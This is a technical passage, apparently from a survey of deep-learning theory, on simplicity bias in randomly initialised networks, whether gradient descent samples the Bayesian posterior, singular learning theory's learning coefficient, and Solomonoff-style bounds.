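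This prior can be very uneven even if every setting of the weights is equally likely, because some functions are produced by many more settings than others. *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with bit strings. Suppose a random string of 1,000 bits describes a function, but the bits after the first end marker have no effect. A function with a 50-bit description, including the marker, is then described by at least 2^950 strings, so its probability is at least 2^(−50). Choosing strings uniformly therefore favours short descriptions, as the Occam bound does. If we chose uniformly among complete descriptions without spare bits, this preference would disappear. Networks can have spare weights too. For example, if all of a hidden unit's outgoing weights are zero, its incoming weights have no effect.

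### An upper bound on complex functions

The Kolmogorov complexity K(f) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes f. Anyone who knows the parameter-function map and the distribution of the weights can work out P(f) for every function and assign each a codeword of about log₂(1/P(f)) bits. A description of the map plus this codeword is then a program for f, so K(f) is at most log₂(1/P(f)) + c, where c depends on the map but not on f. Rearranging gives

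P(f) ≤ 2^(−K(f) + c).

Complex functions must therefore be rare. No algorithm can compute K(f), so Valle Pérez and colleagues replace it with a computable estimate K̃(f) and use the bound P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK̃(f) + b), where a and b again depend only on the map.

The bound does not guarantee that simple functions are common. Louis (2025), in *Inductive bias and feature-learning, two challenges understanding DNNs*, points out that it holds even for a uniform distribution. For example, a map could use 128 random bits directly as the outputs of a function on 128 inputs. Every function then has probability 2^(−128) and a complexity of not much more than 128 bits, so the bound holds even though the map favours no function over another. The bound also holds for any other map with a short description, including maps that make bad learners. Only measurement or a separate proof can show how strongly a given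 network favours simple functions.

### Counting functions in a small network

Valle Pérez and colleagues measured this for a network with seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units and one output. The inputs have 128 possible combinations, so there are 2^128, or about 3 × 10^38, possible functions, and the network can represent almost all of them. They drew up to 10^10 random settings of the roughly 2,000 weights. If all functions were equally likely, the chance of seeing any function twice would be less than one in a billion billion. Instead, the r-th most common function had a probability of about 1/(89r), so the most common one made up about 1% of the sample. A sample of this size can show only probabilities spanning about ten orders of magnitude. If the same pattern continues to the rarest function, the full range is about 39 orders of magnitude.

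Each function's complexity was measured as the Lempel–Ziv complexity of its 128 outputs written as a string, which counts the new patterns that appear as one reads along the string. All the common functions had low complexity. Other complexity measures, including the size of the smallest Boolean formula for the function, gave similar results. Changing the distribution of the weights had little effect. A four-layer convolutional network applied to 1,000 CIFAR-10 images showed the same trend, with complexity measured by the share of images near a decision boundary.

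Part of this preference is for functions whose output hardly varies. Louis cites a proof for the perceptron, a single unit that adds up its weighted inputs and outputs 1 if the sum is positive. Without an offset, every number of 1s among its outputs is equally likely. On 128 inputs, the function that always outputs 0 therefore has a probability of about 1/128, the same as that of all functions with exactly 64 ones combined. A constant function cannot fit data that contain both labels, so this part of the bias does little to explain learning from such data.

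### How strong the preference has to be

The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. If each has a prior probability proportional to 2^(−αK), their total probability is proportional to 2^((1−α)K). With α = 1, the two exponentials cancel, so all levels of complexity are equally likely. With α = 0.9, functions of complexity 120 are together about 1,000 times as likely as those of complexity 20, even though each simple function is still far more likely than each complex one.

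Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, tested whether this difference matters by varying the strength of the preference. They used tanh units, whose output levels off for large inputs, because the strength is hard to vary with ReLU units. Deep tanh networks become chaotic when the random weights are large, meaning small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer. The networks had seven binary inputs and ten layers of 40 units. With a standard deviation of 1 for the weights, the prior was spread almost evenly over levels of complexity. With a standard deviation of 8, the simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as likely as the average function, but complex functions dominated the prior because there are so many of them.

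Mingard and colleagues then trained both networks on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the rest. The network with the stronger bias towards simple functions generalised much better on simple targets, but both networks did badly on very complex ones. A learner that chose uniformly among all functions fitting the data did no better than chance on any target. Fully connected tanh networks also generalised worse on MNIST and CIFAR-10 when their initial weights were larger.

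Larger starting weights change both the prior and how training proceeds, so worse generalisation alone does not show which is responsible. Better evidence comes from a prediction by Mingard and colleagues, who multiplied the prior for each level of complexity by the chance that the best functions at that level would fit the training set. For several targets and training set sizes, the result closely matched the complexity of the functions that training found. The prior therefore explains most of the difference in this small system. The experiment also shows that the prior depends on the type of unit and, for tanh units, on the size of the starting weights.

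### Does training sample from this prior?

Louis separates two hypotheses. The first is that random networks strongly favour simple functions. The second, which we can call the sampling hypothesis, is that training picks each function that fits the data with a probability roughly proportional to its prior probability, so the optimiser has only a secondary effect. Random networks could favour simple functions even if that preference had no effect on training.

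If the sampling hypothesis holds exactly, the prior comes with a guarantee. Let P(S) be the probability that a random network fits all n examples in the training set S. The Bayesian posterior gives each function that fits S the probability P(f)/P(S) and all others zero. Its divergence from the prior is ln(1/P(S)), so by a PAC-Bayes theorem its average error ε satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ,

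−ln(1 − ε) ≤ (ln(1/P(S)) + ln(2n/δ)) / (n − 1).

For example, if a random network fits 10,000 labels with probability 10^(−400), the average error is at most 8.9% with 95% confidence. Valle Pérez and colleagues applied this bound to trained networks by assuming, informally, that stochastic gradient descent samples almost uniformly from the weights with zero training error.

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, tested this assumption. In their main task, networks learned to tell even from odd digits, with 10,000 MNIST training images and 100 test images. They counted two networks that fitted the training data as the same function if they gave the same labels to the test images, which leaves 2^100, or about 10^30, possible functions. To estimate how often training finds each one, they trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units a million times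 from different random starting weights, stopping as soon as it fitted all the training data. To estimate the posterior, they used the fact that an infinitely wide random network is a Gaussian process, which is a distribution over functions. They conditioned it on the training data and drew a million functions from it.

The same few tens of functions accounted for 90% of the probability under both training and sampling. The two methods typically gave a function probabilities within a factor of ten of each other. The average test error was 1.88% for training and 1.61% for sampling. Mingard and colleagues also found good agreement between the methods for convolutional networks on pictures of clothing, a recurrent network on film reviews and several variants of gradient descent.

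The agreement is less striking than it might seem with 10^30 possible functions. Both learners got more than 98% of the images right, so the common functions were the correct labelling and versions of it with a few mistakes. Mingard and colleagues found that mistakes on different images were nearly independent. Two accurate learners that tend to mislabel the same few images will therefore give similar probabilities to whole labellings, even if they produce those labellings in different ways.

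The two methods gave different results on a harder task, in which 20% of the training labels were randomised. Training had a test error of 13.4%, compared with 5.8% for sampling. Functions that both methods found made up 99.3% of the sampling probability but only 24.3% of the training probability, so most training runs ended at functions that never appeared in the sample. Training settings also affected test error. With one common optimiser and loss, raising the batch size from 32 to 512 increased the error from 1.13% to 2.67%, although the prior was the same.

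### Guessing weights without gradients

A Gaussian process only approximates a network of finite width. We can test a finite network directly by drawing weights at random until the network fits the training data, a method known as guess and check. This samples exactly from the posterior, but the number of attempts needed rises steeply with the number of examples. A classifier that labelled examples by coin flip would need about 65,000 attempts on average to fit 16 examples with binary labels, and about four billion to fit 32.

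In 2022, Chiang and others reported that networks found by guess and check generalised about as well as trained ones. They proposed the volume hypothesis: among the weights that fit the data, those that generalise well occupy much more space than those that don't. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced the result to poorly chosen starting weights. They collected 2,000 small convolutional networks with each method, using 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With the original starting weights, trained networks averaged 83.6% test accuracy and guess-and-check networks averaged 82.8%. With standard starting weights, training reached 96.3%.

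Guess and check was unaffected because multiplying all weights in a layer of these ReLU networks by the same positive number changes the size of the outputs but not the predicted labels. Gradient descent is affected because, when the outputs are large, the loss becomes tiny as soon as the labels are right, and training practically stops. When Peleg and Hein started gradient descent from networks that already fitted the data by chance, it improved almost all of them. Wider networks also did better than narrower ones when trained with gradient descent, but not under guess and check.

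These tests used at most 32 training images. Yang and others (2026) studied much larger training sets using methods from molecular simulation, and often found that typical well-fitting networks did as well as or better than trained ones. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, suggest that the amount of data explains the conflict. They studied networks with 76,000 to 152,000 weights, each either +1 or −1, on ten-class problems. They ran a random walk through the weights, rather than guessing weights until some fit the data, and steered it away from combinations of training and test accuracy it had already visited often. They estimated how many networks have each combination from how strongly they had to steer the walk to make it visit all combinations equally. Some runs took more than three weeks.

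The table gives test accuracies for their basic network. "Random" means the most common accuracy among networks that fit all the training images.

| Training images | MNIST, random | MNIST, trained | Fashion-MNIST, random | Fashion-MNIST, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 31.7% | 58.8% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 62.1% | 76.5% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 67.3% | 76.4% |

The gap in percentage points shrinks as the data grow, as it did in most of the other comparisons. But both methods are approaching 100%, which shrinks any gap. With 30 MNIST images, the random network made 1.7 times as many errors as the trained one, and with 600 it made 2.2 times as many. On Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing pictures, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4. The results therefore only partly support the volume hypothesis, and 600 images is still a small training set.

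*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo et al., 2025) proves that sampling is worse than gradient descent in one simple setting, matrix factorisation. Guess and check generalises less well there as the factors get wider. This can happen because each entry in the product of two very wide random matrices is a sum of many independent terms, and the entries become almost independent of each other. The known entries then give little information about the missing ones. Gradient descent from small weights instead tends towards low-rank products.

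### A guarantee for guess and check

Buzaglo and colleagues proved that guess and check generalises well if a narrow network could have produced the labels. They call this narrow network the teacher and the randomly drawn one the student. Let p be the probability that a random student computes the same function as the teacher. With two labels and no noise, guess and check returns a network with error at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, once the number of examples reaches

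n = (ln(1/p) + 3·ln(2/δ)) / ε.

We can prove this by drawing the whole sequence of random networks before seeing any data. A copy of the teacher appears after about 1/p draws, and it fits every possible training set, so the learner never needs to go much further. The learner is in effect choosing from about 1/p functions fixed in advance, so the bound for finite classes gives the result.

To find p, Buzaglo and colleagues assume that each weight is equally likely to take any of Q values, including zero, and that a unit outputs zero when its input is zero. A student then computes the teacher's function if some of its units copy the teacher's and all its other units have outgoing weights of zero, whatever those other units' incoming weights are.

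The earlier task of learning the product of two unknown signs out of 1,000 shows how much this helps. A teacher with two ReLU units and weights of −1, 0 and 1 can label every input correctly. A student with one hidden layer of 1,000 units has about a million weights. To match the teacher, it needs the right values for 2,002 incoming weights and offsets, 1,000 outgoing weights and one final offset, so p is at least 3^(−3003). About 133,000 examples are then enough for 2.5% error with 99% confidence, while the bound for the full class of students is 44 million. With labels of ±1, an error of 2.5% is a squared error of 0.1, for which the lower bound for fixed kernels was 449,550 examples.

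For deeper networks, d_l denotes the width of the student's layer l and t_l the width of the teacher's, with the inputs as layer 0. In an ordinary fully connected network, ln(1/p) is at most Σ(t_l·d_(l−1) + t_l)·ln Q, so the student's width multiplies the teacher's. If each unit also has a scale factor that can switch it off, the bound becomes Σ(t_l·t_(l−1) + 2d_l)·ln Q, and the student's width is only added. Similar results hold for convolutional networks, and for two-layer networks with continuous weights if the data lie at least a minimum distance from the teacher's boundaries.

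This comes closer to a complete characterisation than anything else known for networks of ordinary width and depth. The prior is explicit, the sample complexity follows from it, and the learner uses exactly that prior. However, the learner is useless in practice, because the guarantee on the number of draws is about 10^1,433 even in the example with two signs. It is also unclear whether real data have a narrow enough teacher. Buzaglo and colleagues estimated that for the bound to match the roughly 30% error of an 18-layer residual network on ImageNet, the teacher could have only about 241,000 weights of 2 bits each. The teacher would then have to label ImageNet without error while fitting in a 60 kB file. The compressed classifier of Zhou and colleagues took up 452 kB and still mislabelled about 40% of the images.

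### From guessing to gradient descent

The guarantee could carry over to trained networks even if training did not sample functions exactly as guess and check does. Buzaglo and colleagues also proved that, with high probability over the training set, the share of networks with error above ε, among those that fit the training data, falls exponentially as the number of examples grows. If someone showed that training never makes any set of functions more than c times as likely as guess and check does, trained networks would have nearly the same guarantee with about 6·ln(c)/ε additional examples. For c = 10 and ε = 0.1, that is about 138 examples.

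The agreement within a factor of ten that Mingard and colleagues found in 2020 would therefore be more than close enough. But it covers only functions common enough to appear in a sample, while the guarantee depends on the rare ones that generalise badly. Their experiment with noisy labels shows that training can concentrate on functions that sampling almost never finds. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because no narrow teacher would explain such labels, but it shows that we can't assume the required limit on c holds.

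Feature learning is another reason to expect training to differ from sampling. When an infinitely wide random network is conditioned on data with a squared-error loss, its average prediction is the same as that of kernel regression with a fixed kernel. Sampling from it therefore cannot beat the kernel lower bound on products of signs, but trained networks that adapt their features can do better on similar targets. The main MNIST test could not show this advantage, because the neural tangent kernel, which keeps the features fixed, also had an error of only 1.69%. Mingard and colleagues themselves wrote in 2025 that stochastic gradient descent probably enables feature learning, and that much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 likely comes from biases that the optimiser adds to the initial preference for simple functions.

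## Does singular learning theory supply the missing description?

How strongly random weights favour a function depends on how much of the weight space computes it. Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe began to develop around 2000, measures how much of the weight space comes close to the true function and uses this to calculate how well a Bayesian learner predicts. Its central quantity, the learning coefficient, makes "a preference for simple functions" precise. But the coefficient depends on the true function, and the theorems about it concern Bayesian learning rather than gradient descent.

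### Why the classical formulas fail for networks

A Bayesian learner starts with a prior density over the weights w. After n examples, its posterior is proportional to the prior times the probability that w gives to those examples. The loss is −ln of the probability given to the correct answer, and the excess loss K(w) is the average loss of w minus that of the true distribution. We assume that the truth is realizable, meaning that K(w) = 0 for some w.

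Classical statistics assumes that exactly one setting of the weights is best and that the excess loss K rises quadratically in every direction around it. With n examples, this setting can't be distinguished from others whose excess loss is below about 1/n. These settings fill an ellipsoid about 1/√n wide in each of d directions, where d is the number of weights, so their share of the prior is about n^(−d/2). The expected excess loss of the learner's predictions is then about d/(2n). For a million weights and 50,000 examples, this is 10, while guessing uniformly among ten categories has a loss of only 2.3.

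Networks violate the assumption because many parameter settings compute the same function. For example, the function stays the same if we swap two hidden units together with their connections, or if we scale up a ReLU unit's incoming weights and scale down its outgoing weights by the same factor. If every setting had the same number of directions that leave the function unchanged, we could subtract that number from d and keep the classical formula, but some settings have more of these directions than others.

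A network with a single hidden unit, f(x) = a·tanh(bx), shows the difference. If the true function is ½·tanh(x/2), the only correct weights are a = b = ½ and a = b = −½, and K rises quadratically around each. If the true function is zero, the weights are correct whenever a = 0 or b = 0, so they form two crossing lines. As Levine (2026) explains in *Math for AI safety*, the classical formulas require K to curve in every direction, and K is flat along such lines.

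### Measuring simplicity by volume

When the true function is zero, the unit's excess loss near the crossing is proportional to a²b². We can see how this affects the volume of good weights by comparing the loss a²b² with the ordinary bowl a² + b² over the square where both weights range from −1 to 1. For the bowl, the weights with excess loss below ε form a disc of area πε. For a²b², they satisfy |ab| ≤ √ε, and integrating over this region gives an area of 4√ε·(1 + ½ln(1/ε)).

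| Tolerated excess loss ε | Area for x² + y² | Area for x²y² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0314 | 1.32 |
| 0.0001 | 0.000314 | 0.224 |
| 0.000001 | 0.00000314 | 0.0316 |

Each time the tolerance shrinks by a factor of 100, the disc shrinks by 100 as well, but the region around the crossing lines shrinks only by a factor of six or seven. In general, the volume of near-optimal weights behaves for small ε like

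V(ε) ≈ c·ε^λ·(ln(1/ε))^(m−1).

The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, and m is its multiplicity. The bowl has λ = 1 and m = 1, while x²y² has λ = ½ and m = 2. A lower λ means that good weights are more plentiful. λ is at most d/2, its value in the classical case.

For more complicated losses, one computes λ by changing coordinates until the loss is a product of powers. Pepin Lehalleur (2024), in *Singular learning theory*, gives the example x²y²(x + y)², which is zero on three lines that cross at one point. Substituting y = xt turns the loss into x⁶t²(1 + t)² and the area element dx·dy into |x| dx·dt. A factor with exponent k in the loss and h in the area element contributes (h + 1)/k, and λ is the smallest contribution. Here x contributes 2/6, while t and 1 + t contribute ½ each, so λ = ⅓. A theorem by Heisuke Hironaka guarantees that suitable coordinates exist whenever the loss is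 real-analytic, meaning that it equals its own power series around each point, but they are hard to find for a large network.

### What a Bayesian learner pays for complexity

Averaged over the prior, the model assigns some probability to the whole dataset. The free energy F_n is minus the logarithm of that probability, so a low free energy means that the model predicted the data well. Watanabe proved that, for large n,

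F_n = n·L_n + λ·ln n − (m − 1)·ln ln n + a bounded random term,

where L_n is the average loss of the best weights on the n examples. The two middle terms come from the volume formula. The weights that the data cannot rule out are those with excess loss below about 1/n, and their share of the prior is roughly V(1/n). Minus the logarithm of that share is λ·ln n − (m − 1)·ln ln n, up to a constant.

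Watanabe also proved that the expected excess loss of the Bayesian prediction on new data is about λ/n. Pepin Lehalleur gives an identity that makes this plausible. The expected excess loss after n examples equals the expected growth of the penalty when one more example arrives, which is about λ·ln(n + 1) − λ·ln n, or λ/n. If the formula applied to the million-weight network with 50,000 examples, an excess loss of 0.1 would require λ to be about 5,000, a hundredth of d/2.

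The same formula holds for separate regions of the weight space, each with its own loss and coefficient, and the posterior favours the region with the lowest free energy. Suppose that region A has an average loss 0.01 higher than region B, but that its coefficient is lower by 10. Ignoring the smaller terms, B overtakes A when

0.01·n = 10·ln n,

which happens at about n = 9,100. The change is abrupt. At 8,600 examples the odds are about 100 to 1 in favour of the simpler region A, and at 9,630 they are about 100 to 1 in favour of the more accurate region B. If the two regions had the same loss, A would keep its advantage, with odds of n^10, or 10^30 at a thousand examples. A Bayesian learner therefore prefers simple solutions at first, accepts more complex ones as the data justify them, and among equally accurate solutions ends up with the simplest.

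### Estimating the coefficient of a trained network

Theorists have computed learning coefficients exactly for only a few kinds of networks, mainly linear networks of any depth, which Miki Aoyagi solved, and some networks with one hidden layer. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) gives an algorithm that computes them for any polynomial loss in two weights. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) derives a formula for an upper bound on the coefficient in networks with one hidden layer of analytic units.

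For other networks, researchers estimate the coefficient by sampling. In *The Local Learning Coefficient*, Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) restrict the volume formula to a small ball around the trained weights w*. If the volume in that ball grows like ε^λ and we draw weights with probability proportional to e^(−nβK), the average excess loss of the draws is λ/(nβ), so multiplying it by nβ gives λ. Lau and colleagues set β = 1/ln n, following a result of Watanabe's, and add a penalty for moving away from w*. Their sampler repeatedly takes a gradient step on a small batch, with a pull back towards w* and random noise. Each draw takes about as much computation as one training step.

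On deep linear networks with up to 100 million weights, the estimates agreed closely with Aoyagi's exact values. Nobody can run the same check on language models. *From Global to Local* (2025) notes that such samplers have no convergence guarantees for neural networks, and *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025) notes that researchers often use values of β other than those the theory prescribes because the sampler behaves better with them. Daniel Murfet, a mathematician who leads much of the work applying the theory to deep learning, told Filan in *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* that the absolute values for language models are most likely wrong. He puts more trust in how the estimates change during training.

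The coefficient has one clear advantage over the flatness measures behind many PAC-Bayes bounds. Rescaling ReLU units can change flatness but not λ, because λ stays the same under any smooth, reversible change of coordinates, as Lau and colleagues proved. They trained an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 with different settings. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum each led to a lower estimate of λ and higher test accuracy. Training loss reached zero in most runs, so the coefficient reflected a difference that the training loss did not. This correlation across settings does not establish that the lower coefficient caused the better accuracy.

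### Does a low coefficient mean a compressible network?

Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, connected the coefficient to description length. Suppose a sender transmits n examples by first describing a model and then encoding the data with its help. The receiver already knows the architecture. They proved that some code of this kind needs only

λ·ln n − (m − 1)·ln ln n + a bounded term

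more than the ideal code for someone who knows the true distribution, measured in units of 1/ln 2, or about 1.44 bits. The code gives short names to models that occupy a large volume of weights, since these need less precision to specify. The classical version of this result has d/2 in place of λ.

A description this short would also give a useful Occam bound. If a classifier with a description of λ·ln n such units fitted all n examples, its error rate would be at most (λ·ln n + ln(1/δ))/n, which exceeds Watanabe's λ/n mainly by the factor ln n. The theorem does not give such a bound, because it holds only for large n and leaves a term of unknown size. However, work on short programs includes a non-asymptotic bound derived from weight volumes.

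Urdshals and colleagues then tested whether the estimated coefficient predicts how far real networks can be compressed. They used models of up to 6.9 billion weights from Pythia, a family of language models with copies saved at many points in training. They rounded the weights of each copy to fewer and fewer values until the loss had risen by 0.5. Copies with a higher estimated coefficient needed finer rounding, and the relationship was nearly linear (R² = 0.98) over a large range of training.

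This is good evidence that the sampler measures something real in large transformers, but it is weaker than the figure suggests. Along each curve, the coefficient and the required precision both rise during training, and any two quantities that rise steadily together will correlate strongly. Urdshals and colleagues also left some copies out of the fits because they fell outside the straight range. The theory itself predicts the result only loosely. Its leading term for the number of bits per weight is (λ/d)·log₂(1/ε). Since λ is at most d/2, this is at most half a bit at a tolerance of ε = 0.5, so the terms the formula omits must account for much of the precision the networks needed.

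### Skalse's objection

In 2023 Joar Skalse, an AI safety researcher who had worked on the parameter-function map, argued that singular learning theory does not explain why neural networks generalise. Watanabe's formula implies that a learner will predict well if λ is low relative to the amount of data, but it gives no reason to expect functions with low λ to describe the world correctly. In Skalse's view, the theorem shows that the learner does well relative to the prior built into it, which helps only if we have a separate reason to believe that prior.

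Skalse illustrated this with a learner for polynomials of degree four. The coefficient of x⁴ is a single weight, the coefficient of x³ is a product of two weights, and so on to the constant term, which is a product of five. Both the constant function 1 and x⁴ fit the single data point (1, 1). He argued that x⁴ has the lowest learning coefficient because more of the weights can vary freely around it, so the learner prefers x⁴, which most people would call the more complicated answer.

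When inputs are spread over an interval, λ is in fact 5/2 for both functions, and only the multiplicity favours x⁴ (11 against 7). A smaller example illustrates his point without this difficulty. Suppose the learner uses f(x) = a³ + bx⁴, with both weights between −2 and 2. Near the function x⁴, a is close to zero, so small changes in a barely change a³, and λ = 1/6 + 1/2 = 2/3. Near the constant 1, f changes in proportion to small changes in either weight, so λ = 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. The region of weights where a³ and b are both within 0.01 of their values for x⁴ has about 65 times the area of the corresponding region for the constant 1. Writing the constant term as a cube is enough to produce this preference, and the theory does not rule that out.

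Murfet granted that one can build such models. He answered that the learning coefficient measures what it takes to refine nearly correct weights within a given model, and was never meant to measure the complexity of a function in itself, as Kolmogorov complexity does. He thinks the theory comes close to explaining how a model with far more weights than examples can generalise at all. But he said that it does not explain why neural networks in particular generalise on the data people care about, and that any explanation must include something specific to neural networks.

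Skalse replied that this was exactly his criticism. The two also agreed that the theory usefully restates the second question. For single networks drawn from the posterior, the expected loss on new data is about L₀ + (λ + ν)/n, where L₀ is the lowest loss the model can reach and ν is the singular fluctuation, another quantity from Watanabe's theory. The question then becomes why L₀, λ and ν are all low for networks on natural data. Skalse still expected more from studying the parameter-function map directly.

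Other participants in the discussion tried to supply the missing ingredient. One argued that when a wide network fits data generated by a narrower one, it has spare units, which add freedom and lower λ. The single tanh unit behaves this way, with λ equal to ½ when the true function needs no unit and 1 when it needs one. Another pointed out that when two neighbouring straight pieces of a ReLU network's output line up, the unit responsible for the bend between them can move without affecting the output, so simpler functions leave more weights free. In the polynomial, by contrast, much of the freedom comes from rescaling the factors of a product and is the same almost everywhere.

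Skalse asked whether the first argument simply assumes that the network's preferences match the world. It partly does. Someone could prove mathematically that functions of narrow networks have low coefficients in wide ones, but the argument also assumes that real data resemble the output of narrow networks, which is a claim about the world. Buzaglo and colleagues' guarantee for guess and check relies on the same assumption of a narrow teacher, and it holds for finite n.

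Skalse thinks that low coefficients probably do go with simple functions in actual networks. He concluded that if we assume this and a general bias towards simple functions, we no longer need singular learning theory. But we still need it when outputs are continuous, because the probability that random weights compute a given function exactly is then often zero. We have to ask instead how fast the volume of nearby weights shrinks as the error tolerance shrinks, which is what the learning coefficient measures. Skalse is right, however, that measuring a preference for some functions does not explain why that preference suits the data, a gap that also matters for learning human values.

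### A coefficient for every possible truth

In principle, an architecture determines a learning coefficient for each distribution that could have generated the data. These coefficients would rank the distributions by simplicity without reference to training, as the first part of a characterisation requires. The prior over weights would hardly matter, because if it is positive everywhere, its shape affects only the bounded term.

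But nobody can write this list down for the networks in use. Pepin Lehalleur points out that because λ depends on the unknown true distribution, we can almost never know its exact value in practice. Researchers instead use the training data to estimate λ at the weights found by training. Like a bound computed after training, this estimate describes only one trained network. It is also less well justified than such a bound, because the definition of λ assumes that w* is a minimum of the expected loss on new data. Pepin Lehalleur calls it a mystery why the estimates behave so well at other weights and what they measure there.

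The theorems also fall short of what the second part requires. The expression λ/n is the leading term of an approximation that becomes exact as n grows, but it does not bound the error at any particular n. The loss x²y² shows how slow this convergence can be. In theory, the posterior eventually concentrates where the lines x = 0 and y = 0 cross, because the multiplicity is highest there. With a tolerance of 0.0001, which corresponds to about 10,000 examples, only 18% of the near-optimal area lies in the square with |x| and |y| below 0.1. With a tolerance of 10^(−12), or about a trillion examples, the share is 69%. Concentration is faster when the coefficients themselves differ, but the bounded terms can still matter. Murfet told Filan that these terms were not negligible at the sample sizes in his group's experiments with a small network.

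Pepin Lehalleur notes that Watanabe's proofs contain bounds for every n, but knows of nobody who has applied them. He adds that examples from small models suggest the theory can give sensible results at moderate sample sizes where classical asymptotics fail.

ReLU networks raise a further problem, because their outputs have kinks and the loss need not be analytic. Skalse gave the example of the loss min(|x|, |y|), which is also zero on two crossing lines. For x²y², the band of near-optimal weights widens towards the crossing, so the posterior gathers there. For min(|x|, |y|), the band has the same width along both lines, so the posterior stays spread out however much data arrives. According to Pepin Lehalleur, researchers in practice treat real networks as close enough to analytic, which seems to work well in experiments.

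### From the Bayesian posterior to gradient descent

A Bayesian learner averages the predictions of all weight settings in proportion to their posterior probability, whereas gradient descent returns a single setting. Levine calls it a central open question whether the geometry behind Watanabe's theorem also predicts which solution gradient descent selects. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) also describes applying singular learning theory to networks trained by stochastic optimisation as a proposal. The proposal treats the neighbourhood of each point along the training path as if it were part of a Bayesian model.

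*Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (Larsson, 2026) provides the most direct theoretical support. Larsson studies gradient descent with random noise of equal strength in every direction, starting from weights with zero loss, in the limit of a small learning rate. In a heuristic calculation for the loss x²y², the weights wander along one of the two lines of zero loss, x = 0 or y = 0, until they reach the crossing, where they stay. The valley floor is wider near the crossing, so random motion across the valley pulls the weights towards the crossing. For a general analytic loss, Larsson derives a candidate for the limiting motion, in which the weights move from less singular regions to more singular ones, where good weights are more plentiful.

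Larsson has not proved that the actual process converges to this candidate. His method does not directly extend to losses that are not analytic, or to ordinary stochastic gradient descent, where the noise depends on the data and differs between directions. His result concerns the loss on a fixed training set, whereas Watanabe's coefficient comes from the expected loss on new data. The motion along the valley is also slow. In his scaling, one unit of time corresponds to 1/η² steps at learning rate η, which is a million steps for η = 0.001.

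Experiments offer another kind of support. The abrupt switch between regions A and B suggests that training might also proceed in stages, with the loss falling and the coefficient rising at each one. Lau and colleagues cite this pattern in a small network, where Murfet said that stochastic gradient descent seemed to do what the posterior favours. In language models with about three million weights, his group found four or five stages of training that are mostly invisible in the loss curve. However, *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) describes the theory as verified for Bayesian learning in small models, and its connection to stages in ordinary training as only conjectural.

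There is not yet a proof even for deep linear networks, whose training theorists can follow exactly. Before each drop in the loss, gradient descent slows down near a saddle point, where the loss still decreases in some directions. The local coefficient is defined only at minima, so Levine lists it as an open problem to define the right quantity at a saddle and determine whether it rises from one stage to the next.

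Murfet doubts that anyone will soon settle how the posterior relates to gradient descent. He expects the question to seem more academic if estimates of the coefficient keep matching structures that other methods find in networks. That agreement may be enough to justify using the coefficient as a measurement, since it describes how the loss responds to changes in the weights, whatever method produced them. But without a proven link between the posterior and gradient descent, Watanabe's λ/n result applies only to the Bayesian learner and can't be extended to a network trained by gradient descent.

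## Does training search for short programs?

A Bayesian learner can use computer programs as its hypotheses instead of weight settings. Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964, does this and gives shorter programs higher prior probability. Its error bound holds for any amount of data and any source of inputs. If networks preferred functions with short programs, a similar bound might hold for them. Several recent theorems link network weights to program length, but they concern Bayesian learners or the best possible weights, not the weights that training finds.

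### Predicting with every program at once

In the version that *From SLT to AIT* (Bushnaq, 2025) adapts to labelled data, inputs arrive one at a time, and the learner gives a probability to each of two possible labels before it sees the correct one. Its loss, in bits, is −log₂ of the probability it gave the correct label. Every program that turns an input into these probabilities is a hypothesis. A program p of length ℓ(p) bits starts with weight 2^(−ℓ(p)). After each label, the learner multiplies the program's weight by the probability the program gave that label. The learner's own prediction is the weighted average of the programs' predictions.

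By Bayes' rule, the probabilities that the learner gives to N successive labels multiply to at least Σ 2^(−ℓ(p))·P_p, where P_p is the probability that p gives to all N labels together. This sum is at least as large as any one of its terms, so taking −log₂ gives, for every program p,

total loss of the learner ≤ total loss of p + ℓ(p).

If some program generated the labels, the learner's total excess loss is therefore at most the length of the shortest such program, called the Kolmogorov complexity. Suppose a deterministic 1,000-bit program produces the labels. That program has no loss, so the learner's total loss is at most 1,000 bits. The learner loses at least one bit each time it favours the wrong label, so it does this at most 1,000 times, however many predictions it makes.

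Solomonoff's bound requires the rule that produces the labels to stay the same, but it assumes nothing about how the inputs arise, because the programs only read them. If the learner saw animals photographed outdoors and then animals photographed indoors, the limit of 1,000 errors would still apply to the total across both. The Occam bound does not cover such a switch, because it assumes that all examples come independently from one source. Solomonoff's bound does not specify when the errors occur, which matters once a system is in use.

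### A limit on time and memory

No algorithm can carry out Solomonoff induction, since some programs never stop. Bushnaq therefore gives the machine a fixed amount of memory and stops every program after a fixed number of steps. He also replaces the weights 2^(−ℓ(p)) with a uniform choice among all strings of one fixed length. Shorter programs still get exponentially more weight because they leave more bits unused, as in Buzaglo and colleagues' example of the 1,000-bit strings.

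The inequality above still holds for every program that runs within the limits, but the program that generated the labels may be too slow to be one of them. The learner then has to rely on an approximation. Suppose a fast 2,000-bit program loses 0.01 bits more per label than the program that generated the labels. Over N labels, the learner's excess loss is at most 2,000 + 0.01·N bits, or 0.012 bits per label for a million labels.

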